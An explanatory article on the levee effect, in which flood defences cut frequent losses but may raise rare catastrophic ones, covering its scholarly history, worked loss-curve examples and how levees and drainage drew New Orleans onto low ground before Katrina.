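# Levees, seawalls and AI defences that trade frequent small losses for rare catastrophes

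## What a flood barrier promises and what it leaves open

A levee is a bank of earth that keeps a river, lake or sea off land it would otherwise flood. Floodwalls do the same job in concrete or steel where there is no room for a bank, seawalls line an open coast, and breakwaters stand in the water and weaken waves before they reach the shore. All of these are hard defences, meaning engineered barriers built to keep a hazard out. They are good at stopping the floods that come every few years. Since the 1940s geographers have argued that this success leads people to build on the land behind the barrier and stop preparing for floods, so the rare flood that gets through does far more damage. There is now a similar worry about AI defences, meaning systems that use machine learning to block harms, such as fraud filters and the safeguards on AI models. Even for floods, the evidence that defences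 trade frequent small losses for rare catastrophes is mixed, and much of the argument is about two disasters.

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on 29 August 2005. New Orleans then had about 437,000 residents and lay in a bowl, half of it below sea level, between the natural banks of the Mississippi and the artificial levees along Lake Pontchartrain. The storm drove the sea inland and raised the lake. Levees and floodwalls gave way in several places, and within a day or so water covered about 80% of the city. The US National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina* (Knabb, Rhome and Brown, 2023) attributes $125 billion of damage and 1,392 deaths to the storm across all the states it hit, though earlier versions put the deaths at more than 1,800. The last of the floodwater left New Orleans 43 days after landfall. *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*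 (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) puts the city's population four months after the storm at about 158,000, little more than a third of what it had been.

The Tōhoku tsunami struck the north-east coast of Japan's main island on 11 March 2011, after an undersea earthquake of about magnitude 9. That coast had a long history of tsunamis and some of the world's most elaborate defences against them. The town of Tarō had seawalls about 10 metres high, and engineers had finished a deep-water breakwater across the mouth of Kamaishi's bay in 2009. The waves went over both. In places the water ran up to about 40 metres above sea level. More than 18,000 people died or went missing, and the flooding cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down. Researchers still disagree about whether the seawalls reduced or increased the number of deaths.

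### The terms

Flood specialists distinguish between hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the physical event, such as a river rising two metres above its banks. Exposure is the people and property in the area the water can reach. Vulnerability is the share of those people and that property that the flood kills or destroys. Suppose a low field holds 100 houses worth $200,000 each, and a metre of water destroys 30% of each house's value. The exposure is $20 million and the flood costs $6 million. Raising the houses on posts reduces the vulnerability. Building another 100 such houses there doubles the exposure and, if the hazard and vulnerability stay the same, the loss.

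Many writers use "vulnerability" to cover exposure as well, which hides a difference that matters for levees. A family that throws away its sandbags becomes more vulnerable, while a new street behind the levee adds exposure.

Engineers size a barrier for a particular event, its design level, which is the largest flood, surge or wave that the barrier should withstand. They usually state the design level as a return period: the average interval between events of at least that size. The 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and last year's flood does nothing to postpone the next. In Pielke (1999), in *Nine Fallacies of Floods*, a mayor in the American Midwest recalls of the 1965 flood that "they told us this wouldn't happen again for another 100 years". If the yearly chance is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in N years is 1 − (1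 − p)^N. For the 100-year flood that comes to 26% over thirty years and 63% over a century. (Pielke prints 74% for the century, which is actually the chance of getting through thirty years without one.)

The US Geological Survey (USGS), in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, describes the 100-year standard as a compromise that officials considered fair between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. The size of the 100-year flood is estimated from past records, which are often short, and Pielke cites errors of as much as half the flood's depth. After two years of major flooding on the Salt River in Phoenix, Arizona, what had been the 100-year flood there was reclassified as the 50-year flood. A levee built to the old estimate would have lost half its nominal protection with no change to the levee itself.

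Water gets past a barrier mainly by overtopping or through a breach. In overtopping, water flows over a barrier that is still standing, and the flow stops when the water outside drops below the crest. In a breach, part of the barrier collapses or washes out, leaving a gap through which water can keep pouring long after the peak. Overtopping often causes a breach because the falling water scours the landward side. Knabb and colleagues report that most of the Katrina breaches happened this way, but that a few came before the water reached the top of the floodwalls. A barrier can therefore fail below its design level as well as above it.

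Residual risk is the risk that remains with the defence in place. A town whose levee holds everything up to the 100-year flood still has that 26% chance of a larger one over the life of a thirty-year mortgage, plus the chance that the levee breaches in a smaller flood. Residents may not be able to see this risk on a map. The earth scientist Nicholas Pinter and his co-workers note that American flood-hazard maps leave out land behind levees that the Federal Emergency Management Agency has accredited. They think the omission understates flood risk across the country.

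### Where the idea came from

In 1891 WJ McGee, a scientist who surveyed American flood plains, wrote that as the population grew people had "rushed into" the path of the flood. Gilbert White, one of the geographers who later made this complaint famous, turned it into a criticism of government policy. *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, a Resources for the Future article from about 1959, discusses McGee's remark alongside White's work.

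White went to Washington in 1934 as a new graduate to work on natural resource planning under the New Deal. Two years later the federal government began a nationwide programme of flood control through dams, levees and other works. White's 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*, challenged that programme. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which has built much of the country's levee system, later summarised its argument. Flood works are sometimes less reliable than planners expect, and they can increase the damage when unsuspecting people develop the land they supposedly protect. The Natural Hazards Center, which White founded in Colorado, quotes White's best-known line, "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man." White mainly wanted planners to stop treating levees as the only answer, rather than to do away with them.

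By the late 1950s White's group at the University of Chicago was measuring what had happened on urban flood plains. The country had spent $4 billion on reducing flood danger in the twenty-one years since 1936, but the group found that average yearly flood losses had kept rising and that the rise had not slowed much. Developers sometimes moved onto the flood plain before work on an announced defence had begun, and the group remarked that the Army Corps of Engineers had become, without wanting to, one of the largest real estate developers in the United States.

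Ian Burton and Robert Kates, who had both studied with White at Chicago, widened the subject in the 1960s from floods to natural hazards in general. They treated a hazard as the product of natural events and human use of a place, so people's beliefs about the danger and their choices about it help explain the loss.

*The Levee Love Affair* (Tobin, 1995) gave the "levee effect" the definition that later writers quote. It appeared two years after record floods in the upper Midwest, in which about 70% of the region's levees failed. Tobin accepts that levees are cheap, easy to build and in many respects effective, but argues that a new levee can lead residents to believe that flooding is over. They stop taking precautions, and the apparent safety also attracts more building. When the levee does fail, losses can then be higher than if nobody had built it. In the vocabulary above, complacency raises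 vulnerability and building raises exposure, and the levee effect covers an increase in either.

Raymond Burby, a planning scholar, shifted attention from residents to government. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, argues that the federal government substantially increased the potential for catastrophic property damage in hazardous places by trying to make them safer. He calls this the safe development paradox. He also describes a local government paradox, in which residents suffer most in a disaster, yet local officials pay too little attention to policies that would limit the harm. Burby thinks comprehensive local planning can reduce disaster losses despite both paradoxes. If so, a levee is dangerous only in combination with permissive land-use decisions, and much of the blame for a catastrophe behind a levee lies with whoever allowed people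 to build there.

The term's meaning has since shifted. In *Sociohydrology*, a review of research on how water and societies shape each other, Di Baldassarre, Sivapalan and colleagues (2019) define the safe-development paradox as protection producing a false sense of security, which erodes people's capacity to cope. They also list the opposite, the adaptation effect, in which frequent extreme events leave a population better able to handle the next one. Their paradox is mainly about habits, while Burby's is mainly about buildings, so a city could suffer from one and not the other.

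### The proposition of Kates and colleagues

After Katrina, in a paper that first came out in October 2006, Robert Kates and three co-authors proposed that, over the long term, societies use technology and social organisation to reduce the consequences of fairly frequent events, those with return periods of up to about 100 years. They suggested that this may also make societies more vulnerable to rarer events, leading to catastrophes such as great loss of life or property, mass out-migration, or even the collapse of a society.

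The claim about frequent events is based on long-run case studies. Death rates have fallen for droughts in the United States and Africa, for cyclones in Bangladesh, and for floods and hurricanes in the United States. The picture for property is "less clear" because total damage has risen along with population, wealth and building in hazardous places.

Kates and colleagues say only that preventing frequent small losses "may" make rare catastrophes worse. They are careful because an enormous flood does enormous damage whether or not anyone has been stopping small ones, so a catastrophe alone doesn't prove the claim. Its defenders need to show how suppressing small events increases the size of the large one. Kates and colleagues offer two mechanisms. One is forest fires, where putting out every small fire lets dead wood build up for a big one, and the other is the levee effect, which they use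 to explain New Orleans. The two differ because fuel accumulates by itself once the fires stop, while houses accumulate behind a levee only if people decide to build them, which a government can forbid.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Accounts of the levee effect tend to mix up three claims. The first is that a barrier lowers ordinary losses, and the second is that it raises the tail loss, which is the loss in a rare, very large event. The third and most ambitious is that it raises the expected annual loss, which is the average loss per year, calculated by weighting each possible loss by its yearly probability.

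A levee can lower the average yearly loss from flooding while raising the worst loss. Suppose a town faces only two kinds of flood, one with a 10% yearly chance that costs $10 million and one with a 1% yearly chance that costs $100 million. Each adds $1 million to the average yearly loss, for a total of $2 million. A levee then stops the smaller flood completely, but new building behind it doubles the cost of the larger one to $200 million. The average loss is still $2 million a year. If the new building had added less than $100 million to the cost of the larger flood, the average would have fallen even though the worst loss rose.

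Few people dispute that barriers reduce ordinary flood losses. Pinter's group modelled the Sny Island levee district, on the Mississippi in Illinois and Missouri, with and without its levees, for floods with return periods of 2, 5, 100 and 400 years, and allowed for levee failures. UC Davis reports that the levees prevent about $51 million of damage a year, most of it to farming. Because this estimate includes failures, it is also evidence against the strongest claim, that levees raise average losses. But up to a third of the homes behind the levees and 22% of the commercial buildings faced a higher risk of flood damage with the levees than without them, because levee failures are so destructive. The levees also raise flood levels in neighbouring areas, by up to 8 feet at the town of Hannibal, Missouri. The model compares the same buildings with and without levees, so it does not account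 for any buildings that the levees attracted.

The claim about the worst loss has a plausible mechanism and a vivid case in New Orleans, but for a long time it lacked comparative evidence. Tobin wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet made a comprehensive study of the levee effect, and Pielke repeated the remark in 1999. To know whether a levee made a disaster worse, we need to know how many people would have lived there without it. A single city's history can't settle that, since New Orleans had reasons to grow besides its levees.

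The evidence is thinnest for the average loss. The Chicago finding that losses kept climbing after $4 billion of flood works is weaker support than it is often taken to be, because the country's population and wealth were growing fast and losses might have climbed faster without the works. Even a higher average would not make a levee a mistake, because the land behind it is also valuable to the people who use it. White's group accepted in the 1950s that new building on a flood plain could be justified as long as it did not increase the hazard to others and the occupants understood the risk.

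## How a barrier moves losses from ordinary years to rare ones

Suppose a riverside town has 1,000 houses, each worth 1 unit. Each year it has a 10% chance of a small flood, which destroys 10% of the value of every house, and a 1% chance of a large flood, which destroys 60%. The town loses 100 units in a small flood and 600 in a large one. Multiplying each loss by its yearly probability gives 10 and 6, so the expected annual loss is 16 units. This is an average over a very long run, and in most years the town loses nothing.

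Real rivers produce floods of every size, so the sum becomes an integral. Merz, Elmer and Thieken (2009), in *Significance of “high probability/low damage” versus “low probability/high damage” flood events*, write it as

R = ∫ f(h) D(h) dh

where h is the flood's water level, f(h) is the probability density of that level in a given year, D(h) is the damage it does, and the integral starts at the level where damage begins. Nobody has a damage figure for every possible level. Analysts model a handful of floods instead and treat the stretch between two neighbouring ones as a single event. If the 100-year flood costs $40 million and the 200-year flood $60 million, the stretch between them costs $50 million on average and has a yearly probability of 0.01 − 0.005, so it adds $250,000 to the expected annual loss.

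### The loss curve

A town that loses 16 every year and a town that loses 1,600 once a century have the same expected annual loss. To tell them apart, analysts draw a loss-exceedance curve, which gives, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of losing at least that much. In the example town, the chance of losing at least 100 is 11% (assuming that the two floods never come in the same year), and the chance of losing at least 600 is 1%. With loss on the horizontal axis, the curve is at 0.11 from 0 to 100, at 0.01 from 100 to 600, and at zero beyond that. The area under it is 100 × 0.11 + 500 × 0.01 = 16, the town's expected annual loss. *How are flood risk estimates affected by the choice of return-periods?* (Ward, de Moel and Aerts, 2011) describes measuring this area as one of the most common ways to assess flood risk.

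When the loss is deaths, engineers call the graph a frequency-fatality curve, or FN curve. In the textbook example in TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, one accident kills 10 people with a yearly probability of 1 in 100, and another kills 100 people with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. Each adds an average of 0.1 deaths a year, for a total of 0.2. A hazard that killed one person every five years would have the same average but a very different curve. Engineers have estimated an FN curve for New Orleans, and they often use such curves to argue about what risk is acceptable. The best-known one comes from a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay, whose designers persuaded the regulator by plotting the risk of their tanks alongside that of existing engineering works around the world.

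### Adding a wall

Now the town builds a wall that stops every small flood but no large ones, so the expected annual loss falls from 16 to 6. If the wall also leads people to build behind it, so that property there is worth g times what it would have been without the wall, the large flood costs 600g and the expected annual loss is 6g.

With g = 2, the town has twice as much to lose, and the large flood costs 1,200. The average loss is 12, which is still less than the 16 without the wall. The wall raises the average only if 6g is more than 16, so g must be above about 2.67. For g between 1 and 2.67, the wall lowers the average loss but makes the large flood cost more.

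The wall removes a block from the left-hand end of the loss curve, where small losses are frequent. The block is 100 wide and 0.10 high, so its area is 10. The new building stretches the right-hand end from 600 to 600g at a height of 0.01, which adds an area of 6(g − 1). The break-even point is where the two areas are equal.

More generally, if the wall removes a share s of the average loss, the break-even growth is 1/(1 − s). Merz and colleagues measured, for several places in Germany, the share of the average loss that comes from floods a wall would stop. Floods up to the 100-year size account for 78% of the expected annual loss in Cologne, 77% in the Saxon town of Doebeln and 57% in Eilenburg, also in Saxony. A perfect 100-year wall would break even at growth of about 4.5 times in Cologne, 4.3 in Doebeln and 2.3 in Eilenburg. The figure is lower in Eilenburg because the town centre floods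 only in events rarer than the 100-year flood. In the village of Goetzingen, where most of the property stands well back from the river, the share is under half and the break-even growth is below 2. It seems that places that already keep valuable property off the lowest ground gain the least from a wall and need the least new building to cancel that gain.

These break-even figures are high compared with estimates of actual growth. Merz and colleagues found hardly any data, but what they found suggested that levees added 5 to 10% to the property on American flood plains, and possibly far more in New Orleans.

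The same arithmetic can give a very different answer for other hazards. Merz and colleagues cite a 2004 analysis by Hergarten, which found that the largest events dominate the average loss from earthquakes, forest fires and rockfalls. If small fires account for only a fifth of the average loss, putting all of them out increases the average loss if it makes the big fires more than 25% worse. Kates and colleagues used forest fires and levees as examples of the same trade-off, but it may be much less favourable for fires.

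### A deeper basin and a leaky wall

Besides changing how much property stands behind it, the wall can make a large flood more destructive. Kousky and Zeckhauser (2006) point out in *JARring Actions That Fuel the Floods* that when a levee breaches, a large volume of water that was under pressure in the river pours into the area quickly and does more damage than a slower, more spread-out flood. On low ground, the wall then keeps the water in. Suppose the large flood therefore destroys 90% of the property instead of 60%. The average loss with the wall is now 9g, and the break-even growth falls from 2.67 to 1.78. Even if nobody builds a new house, the large flood costs 900.

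The wall could also be unreliable, with the 60% unchanged. If it breaches in one small flood out of twenty, the town loses 30% of its property in that flood, three times what it would have lost with no wall, because the water arrives all at once. Such a breach has a yearly probability of 0.10 × 0.05, or 1 in 200, and costs 300g, so it adds 1.5g to the average. The total is 7.5g and the break-even growth is 2.13, so even a 5% failure rate uses up a fair part of the margin. With both problems at once, the total is 10.5g and the wall raises average losses once the property behind it has grown by a little more than half (g = 1.52).

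These figures exclude the cost of the wall. At g = 2, with the original assumptions, the wall saves the town an average of 4 a year. If building and maintaining it costs more than that, the town gains nothing on average and risks a larger disaster.

### Thirty quiet years

The town's chance of going thirty years without a flood is about 3% (0.89^30) with no wall and about 74% (0.99^30) with one. An unprotected town has an even chance of flooding within six years. Behind a wall that stops every small flood, it takes 69 years to reach an even chance, so most adults in the town will never see a flood there.

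Local records also stop being informative. Suppose an official estimates the flood risk by averaging the town's losses over the last thirty years. Before the wall, the average would probably be too low or too high, but almost never zero. After the wall, it is zero about three times out of four, so the record is nearly the same for a bad wall as for a good one. The true figure is at least 6 and may be 12 or more.

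Merz and colleagues assume that a flood-warning system, combined with campaigns that keep residents aware of the danger, can cut damage by 20%, which is towards the upper end of what surveys have found. They also cite evidence that how well people act on a warning depends on whether they have been through a flood before. Suppose that the 60% in the example describes a town whose residents still know to move the car and carry things upstairs, and that this saves a fifth of the damage. If they had forgotten, the town would lose 75%. The average loss with the wall becomes 7.5g and the break-even growth is 2.13, the same as for the leaky wall. So even with a generous estimate of how much preparation helps, complacency has a smaller effect than the deeper basin had. Its effect on deaths might be larger, because acting on a warning does more to save lives than to save property.

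### What the land is worth

The discussion so far covers only losses. There would be no flood losses if nobody built beside rivers, but people build there because they benefit from the location.

Suppose each house in the example is worth $200,000. Without the wall, a house loses an average of 1.6% of its value to floods each year, or $3,200. With the wall it loses 0.6%, or $1,200. A family that values living by the river at $2,000 a year more than living up the hill would be worse off building there before the wall and better off building there afterwards. If 2,000 such families join the original 1,000 households, g = 3, which is past the break-even point, and average flood losses rise from $3.2 million a year to $3.6 million. But the original households save $2,000 each and the newcomers gain $800 each after paying for their floods, a total gain of $3.6 million a year, less the cost of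 the wall. In this case the levee effect is just people making good use of land that has become safer.

The example assumes that newcomers pay for their own floods. If the government or other people's insurance premiums cover the losses, a family will build even if living by the river is worth only $500 a year to it, and each such house costs $1,200 a year and brings in $500. The growth behind the wall looks the same in both cases, so measuring g can't show whether the building was a mistake, which depends on who pays and what they knew.

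*Private investment and government protection* (Kousky, Luttmer and Zeckhauser, 2006) models how builders and government respond to each other. In the model, K is the value of private property, p is the probability that it survives, and f(K) is what it would earn if it were perfectly safe. The owners' net profit is f(K) − (1 − p)K. If K is fixed, raising p by one percentage point is worth 1% of K, so the government should be willing to pay up to $10 million for that increase when it protects $1 billion of property. But better protection draws in more property, so each further increase in protection saves more than the last, whereas economists usually expect diminishing returns.

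As a result, a place can settle into more than one stable state. A poorly protected town attracts so little building that the government has no reason to improve the wall, while the same town with a strong wall attracts enough building to justify it. A government that considers only small changes can get stuck in the worse state, which Kousky and colleagues point out can be the underprotected one as easily as the overbuilt one. They assume that owners are fully insured and that a flood destroys everything, and they don't consider banning construction.

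In *An exploration of the link between development, economic growth, and natural risk* (2013), the World Bank economist Stéphane Hallegatte asks how much a fully informed planner would build in a flood-prone area, and how well the planner would protect it, as the economy grew. Under fairly mild conditions, the planner keeps improving the defences and adding property behind them, so floods become rarer and each one costs more. Hallegatte describes this as protection transferring risk from frequent, cheap events to exceptional, expensive ones, and credits the observation to Etkin's *Risk transference and related trends* (1999).

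Using rough figures for New Orleans, Hallegatte finds that the best choice is to have about $59 billion of property in the flood zone, with a 2.2% yearly chance of a flood that destroys half of it. Expected losses are then about $650 million a year, in an area that produces $12 billion a year. As the economy grows by 2.1% a year, the property at risk grows by 2.4% and average losses by 1.5%. Disasters therefore grow faster than the economy while average losses grow more slowly, even though nobody in the model makes an error.

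Hallegatte's model counters the idea that growing disaster losses prove bad planning, but it doesn't show that New Orleans was well planned. It leaves out deaths on the assumption that warnings and evacuation can prevent them, which Katrina had already contradicted. It also assumes that somebody spreads the losses widely. Hallegatte thinks people very likely take too much risk in many places, because those in flood zones often don't know the risk or pay the full cost.

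### Growth that would have happened anyway

The g in the example compares the town with the wall to the same town, at the same date, without it. A before-and-after comparison can easily be mistaken for this one. Suppose the town would have doubled in size with or without the wall. Its expected annual loss would have risen to 32 without the wall but is 12 with it, so the wall saves 20 a year and has attracted nobody. Someone who compared the town before and after the wall was built would find that the loss from the worst flood had doubled from 600 to 1,200, and might wrongly blame the wall.

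Hallegatte (2006), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of the New Orleans Flood Protection System*, asked whether it was worth spending about $27 billion more to protect the city against category 5 hurricanes, the strongest kind, instead of category 4. The value today of avoiding such floods is roughly p × d/(r − m), where p is the yearly probability of a flood, d is the damage, r is the discount rate and m is the yearly growth in damage. Assuming one flood every 130 years on average, which allows for climate change, and $56 billion of damage per flood, he estimated the benefit at $10.7 billion with a 7% discount rate and $42.4 billion with a 3% rate.

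He then supposed that without the stronger defences fewer people would move in, so potential damage would grow half a percentage point a year more slowly. He had no measurement to support that figure. The benefits dropped to $9.5 billion and $28.4 billion. At the lower discount rate, the levee effect removed a third of the project's value, but the project still just about paid for itself. In the example town, a gap of half a point a year would take about two hundred years to reach the break-even growth of 2.67.

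Hallegatte noted that his calculation counts one benefit of better defences as a drawback. Some people would like to live in New Orleans and stay away only because of the floods, and better defences would let them move there. The calculation includes the flood damage they would then risk, which they would have avoided without the wall, but leaves out what they would gain by living in the city. He concluded that a rigorous analysis would need a model of how people choose where to live.

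### One large loss or many small ones

Expected annual loss treats one loss of 600 as equal to six losses of 100, though there are good reasons to think the single large loss is worse. Economists allow for this by raising each loss to a power β before multiplying by its probability, so that large losses count for more than their share when β is above 1. In the example town, the break-even growth falls from 2.67 to 1.90 if β is 1.2, to 1.41 if it is 1.5 and to 1.13 if it is 2. In the last case, 13% more property behind the wall is enough to make the wall a mistake. If nobody builds more behind the wall and the large flood is no worse than before, the wall is an improvement whatever β is.

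A lot depends on how much extra weight large losses deserve, and one reason to give them some is that places recover from them more slowly. If local builders can repair 200 worth of damage a year, a loss of 600 takes three years to repair and a loss of 1,200 takes six. On average, half of the damage is unrepaired during that time. The larger loss therefore leaves twice as much damage unrepaired for twice as long, and the town loses four times as much use of its houses, unless the number of builders has grown with the population. If a year's use of a house is worth 5% of its value, the delay adds 45 to the smaller loss and 180 to the larger. Hallegatte lists other costs that rise in the same way after a very large flood, such as shortages of skilled labour and families who cannot finance repairs. To cover them, he raised his estimate for the New Orleans flooding by half, from $30 billion to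 $45 billion.

Another reason is that the same total loss does more harm when fewer people bear it. In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved that a government can ignore risk aversion when it spreads a loss over enough people. Hallegatte checked this for a $56 billion hurricane. If all Americans shared the bill equally, removing the risk would be worth only about 0.2% more than the average loss. If half the bill fell on the million people in the affected area, removing it would be worth 23% more, or about $13 billion, because some of them would lose as much as 90% of a year's spending. Insurance matters more than engineering here, because a wall that turns frequent small losses into a rare large one does much less harm in a country that pools its losses than in one that leaves them with the people who were flooded.

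Deaths are harder to put on the same scale. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission observed that the public seems to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even when the small ones do more harm in total. Regulators can act on that preference by using frequency-fatality curves to set stricter limits for accidents that kill more people. But when Abrahamsson and Johansson interviewed risk-management professionals in 2006, most leaned the other way. They would accept a chance of a terrible outcome to keep the chance of a mild one, and some said that past a certain number of deaths, further deaths no longer changed how they saw the disaster. Others thought the rational approach was to go by the expected number of deaths.

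Merz and colleagues compared two ways of protecting their German towns. The dike stopped every flood up to the 200-year flood and failed in larger ones, with either 5% or 20% more property behind it. The warning system cut the damage from every flood by 20%, including large ones. The dike was clearly better on expected annual loss with either growth figure. They then multiplied each loss by a penalty of up to 50, which rose with the share of the town's residential property that the flood destroyed. This shrank the dike's advantage, and in Eilenburg, with 20% growth and the harshest penalty, the warning system did better.

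Merz and his co-authors borrowed the size of the penalty from studies of fatal accidents and admitted that applying it to property was questionable. C. M. Rheinberger objected in a published comment that the share of a town's property destroyed might not be a good guide to how averse people are to a flood. In their *Reply to Comment* (2010), they answered that the criticisms were important but that the original paper had already considered most of them. The choice of penalty mattered only when there was a lot of building behind the dike. With 5% growth, the dike beat the warning system in both Doebeln and Eilenburg under every penalty they tried.

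## How levees drew New Orleans onto low ground

Merz and colleagues suspected that levees had added far more property in New Orleans than on other American flood plains. The French founded the city in 1718 on a natural levee, a broad bank of silt that the Mississippi leaves along its edges when it floods. The land slopes down from this bank into what was then swamp, with Lake Pontchartrain beyond. For almost two centuries most residents lived on the bank or a few similar old ridges, but by the end of the twentieth century most lived below sea level.

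Accounts of New Orleans's spread onto low ground usually describe a cycle. A flood leads to a higher levee, the levee and new pumps open lower land to building, the drained land sinks, and the next flood that enters the city does more damage. The city's history fits this fairly well, but how much of the cycle the levees caused is less clear.

### A foot above the last flood

Kates and colleagues count 27 major disasters from river floods and hurricanes in the city's 288 years, or about one every 11 years. After each one, residents rebuilt, often expanded the city, and usually raised the levees. From 1728 the colony required every riverfront landowner to build a levee. Later the rule was to build levees one foot higher than the last high water.

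A levee of that kind is weaker than it looks. If the climate and the river stay the same, the highest flood in a hundred years is as likely to come in the second fifty years as in the first, so a levee only as high as the highest flood of the past fifty years has an even chance of being overtopped in the next fifty. The extra foot improves the odds, but many more people may live behind the levee by the time a higher flood comes. Levees failed in 1816 and 1849, and the water drove many of the city's poor, who lived on the lowest land, out of their homes for up to a month.

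During the great flood of 1927, the authorities dynamited the levee downstream of New Orleans, flooding St Bernard Parish (Louisiana calls its counties parishes) to spare the city. Engineers later built two floodways to carry off high water, and the river became a much smaller danger. Hurricanes threaten the city from the lake on its other side.

### Draining the swamp

By about 1900 the high ground had little room left. A city engineer, A. Baldwin Wood, then invented a pump that could move large amounts of swamp water quickly, and the city began to drain the land to the north. *The Problems of Containment and the Promise of Planning*, by Burby, Nelson and Sanchez, describes a steady advance towards the lake. In the 1920s the state legislature authorised the local levee board to build a stepped seawall 5.5 miles long, about 3,000 feet offshore, and to fill in the lake behind it for housing.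 By the 1950s buildings covered most of the land between the old city and the lake.

Draining this land made it sink. Campanella (2010), in *Delta Urbanism and New Orleans*, explains that levees stop the river from adding fresh silt, while drains take the water out of the soil. The organic matter then rots, and fine grains settle into the gaps it leaves. By 1935 about 30% of the urban area was below sea level, and by 1960 the lakeside subdivisions were one to two metres below it. Natural sinking can explain little of this, since the Corps of Engineers estimated its rate at about 0.4 feet a century in the U.S. Army's *Lake Pontchartrain and Vicinity, Louisiana* (1965), a plan for hurricane defences.

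The position of the pumps made matters worse. In the 1890s engineers put them at the back edge of the built-up area, where they lifted rainwater into canals that ran to the lake. People then built beyond the pumps. As the ground sank, the water in the canals ended up higher than the neighbouring rooftops. Because the canals were open to the lake, the city had to line them with levees and later floodwalls, some of which broke in 2005.

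The storms of these decades show the cycle of flooding, levee building and settlement. A hurricane in 1915 flooded New Orleans to depths of 1 to 8 feet and damaged or destroyed 25,000 buildings. In 1947 the lake rose only 5.5 feet at the city, but the water ran over a neglected bank in neighbouring Jefferson Parish, covered 31 square miles and stopped the pumps. The federal government then built a new 10-foot levee along Jefferson's lakefront. When Hurricane Flossy raised the lake almost as high in 1956, the levee kept the water out. The population of the part of Jefferson that the Corps studied rose from 54,000 in 1950 to 133,000 in 1960.

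Corps engineers wrote that damage from recent storms was of little use for predicting damage from a major one, because the area was growing so fast and the existing barriers stopped moderate hurricanes. They warned that a somewhat larger storm "would cause damage of catastrophic proportions". The 1947 flood had cost $6.6 million in the area they studied, and they estimated that a hurricane with a return period of about 200 years would cost more than $475 million. Much of the difference comes from the larger storm rather than from growth.

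### Betsy and the 79%

In September 1965, Hurricane Betsy flooded the Lower Ninth Ward and most of the city's eastern side, which was still largely empty. Kates and colleagues report that it displaced more than 300,000 people and destroyed 27,000 houses. The Army had sent the Corps's plan to Congress about two months earlier, so Betsy did not prompt the plan, but it must have helped persuade Congress to authorise the project that year.

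The Corps wanted to close off the lake from the sea with barriers and gates, and to raise the levees around it, for about $85 million. In the 1980s it switched to higher levees without the barriers. It designed the project for the 200-year hurricane, which was roughly a fast-moving category 3 hurricane according to *Army Corps of Engineers* (2005), testimony by GAO, Congress's auditors.

To justify the cost, the Corps estimated the project's yearly benefits:

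| Source of benefit | $ million a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flood damage prevented to existing property | 10.8 | 20% |
| Flood damage prevented to property that people would build later | 41.6 | 78% |
| Higher value of newly protected land | 0.7 | 1% |

Without the land values, 21% of the project's benefits are for existing property and 79% for future property. Writers on the levee effect often cite the 79%, which Burby and colleagues describe as the benefit from new development that the project would make possible. That description suggests that the Corps built levees to develop the swamp for housing.

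The Army Corps of Engineers expected metropolitan New Orleans to pass two million people within fifty years and to fill almost all the available land whether or not anyone improved the levees. GAO's *Cost, Schedule, And Performance Problems Of The Lake Pontchartrain And Vicinity, Louisiana* (1976) confirms that the planners considered this building inevitable outside St Charles Parish, to the west.

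The Corps could count the flood damage to a house that a levee would prevent only if someone would have built the house without the levee. Where it thought the levee itself would attract building, in St Charles and in the marsh near Chalmette, east of the city, it counted the rise in land values instead, which came to only $0.7 million a year.

The 79% therefore depends on the levee effect being close to zero. If the Corps was completely wrong, and nobody would have built on the empty land without the project, the benefits would fall to the $10.8 million for existing property plus some gain in land value. The project cost about $3.1 million a year, so protecting existing property was enough to justify it as a whole, at about 3.5 to 1.

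More than half of the project's total benefit came from future building in two eastern districts, Citrus and New Orleans East. The New Orleans East levees were to cost $11 million, but the Corps's estimate of the yearly flood damage there was "None", because only three of the district's 18,300 acres had houses. The case for those levees therefore depended entirely on people who had not yet moved there.

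The forecast that people would settle there with or without the levees looks doubtful. Hurricane Betsy flooded most of the district. State officials told the Corps that St Charles would grow rapidly once the interstate highway and the levee were finished, and local interests asked for levees around some 31 square miles of undeveloped land near Chalmette. The population forecast was also too high. Ikeda and Gordon's *Gales of Creative Destruction* gives the metropolitan area 1.34 million people in 2000. *Lake Pontchartrain, Louisiana, and Vicinity (Hurricane Protection)* (1995), a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers budget paper, gives a ratio of benefits to costs of 3.0, down from 17.6 at the start, though the change of design probably accounts for some of the fall.

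### Filling the east

Kates and colleagues say that the new system doubled the protected area. GAO found that local groups had requested part of the enlargement, including one extension that added 18,800 acres.

Levees were only part of what made the east attractive. The federal government paid 90% of the cost of Interstate 10, which ran through the district to the city centre. The city's planning commission endorsed building there in its 1966 and 1970 plans. A single company owned 32,000 acres of New Orleans East and advertised a planned community for 250,000 people. The collapse of the oil industry in the 1980s ended that project, but by 2000 developers had built about 22,000 homes in the eastern swamps. At two or three people to a home, they would house about an eighth of the city's population. The city's 1999 land-use plan called for more building there, and Burby and colleagues found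 that it did not mention the flood hazard.

Private insurers in the United States mostly do not cover flood damage to homes, so the National Flood Insurance Act of 1968 offered federal cover. Owners of older houses paid a subsidised price, while owners of new ones were supposed to pay the full cost of the risk that remained behind the levees.

Subsidised flood insurance makes an old house on low ground worth more than it otherwise would be, and it encourages the owner to rebuild in the same place after a flood. A full-cost premium makes newcomers pay for their own floods, so it should not attract anyone who would lose by moving there. Insurance at that price may still bring in buyers and lenders who would have refused to face an uninsured loss, but covering such losses is the purpose of insurance. It becomes a problem if the premium is too low, which is an easy mistake to make when a levee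 has left few local floods on record.

### Miami's other choice

Miami faced a similar problem. It has the sea on one side and the Everglades on the other, and from 1906 the state of Florida drained wetland there and sold it for building. Over 135 years, 50 hurricanes passed over or near Miami and 36 over or near New Orleans. In the 1970s Florida began requiring local governments to plan their growth, and it later required them to steer people away from the most hazardous coastal land. In 1975 Dade County drew a boundary to keep the city from spreading further into the western wetlands.

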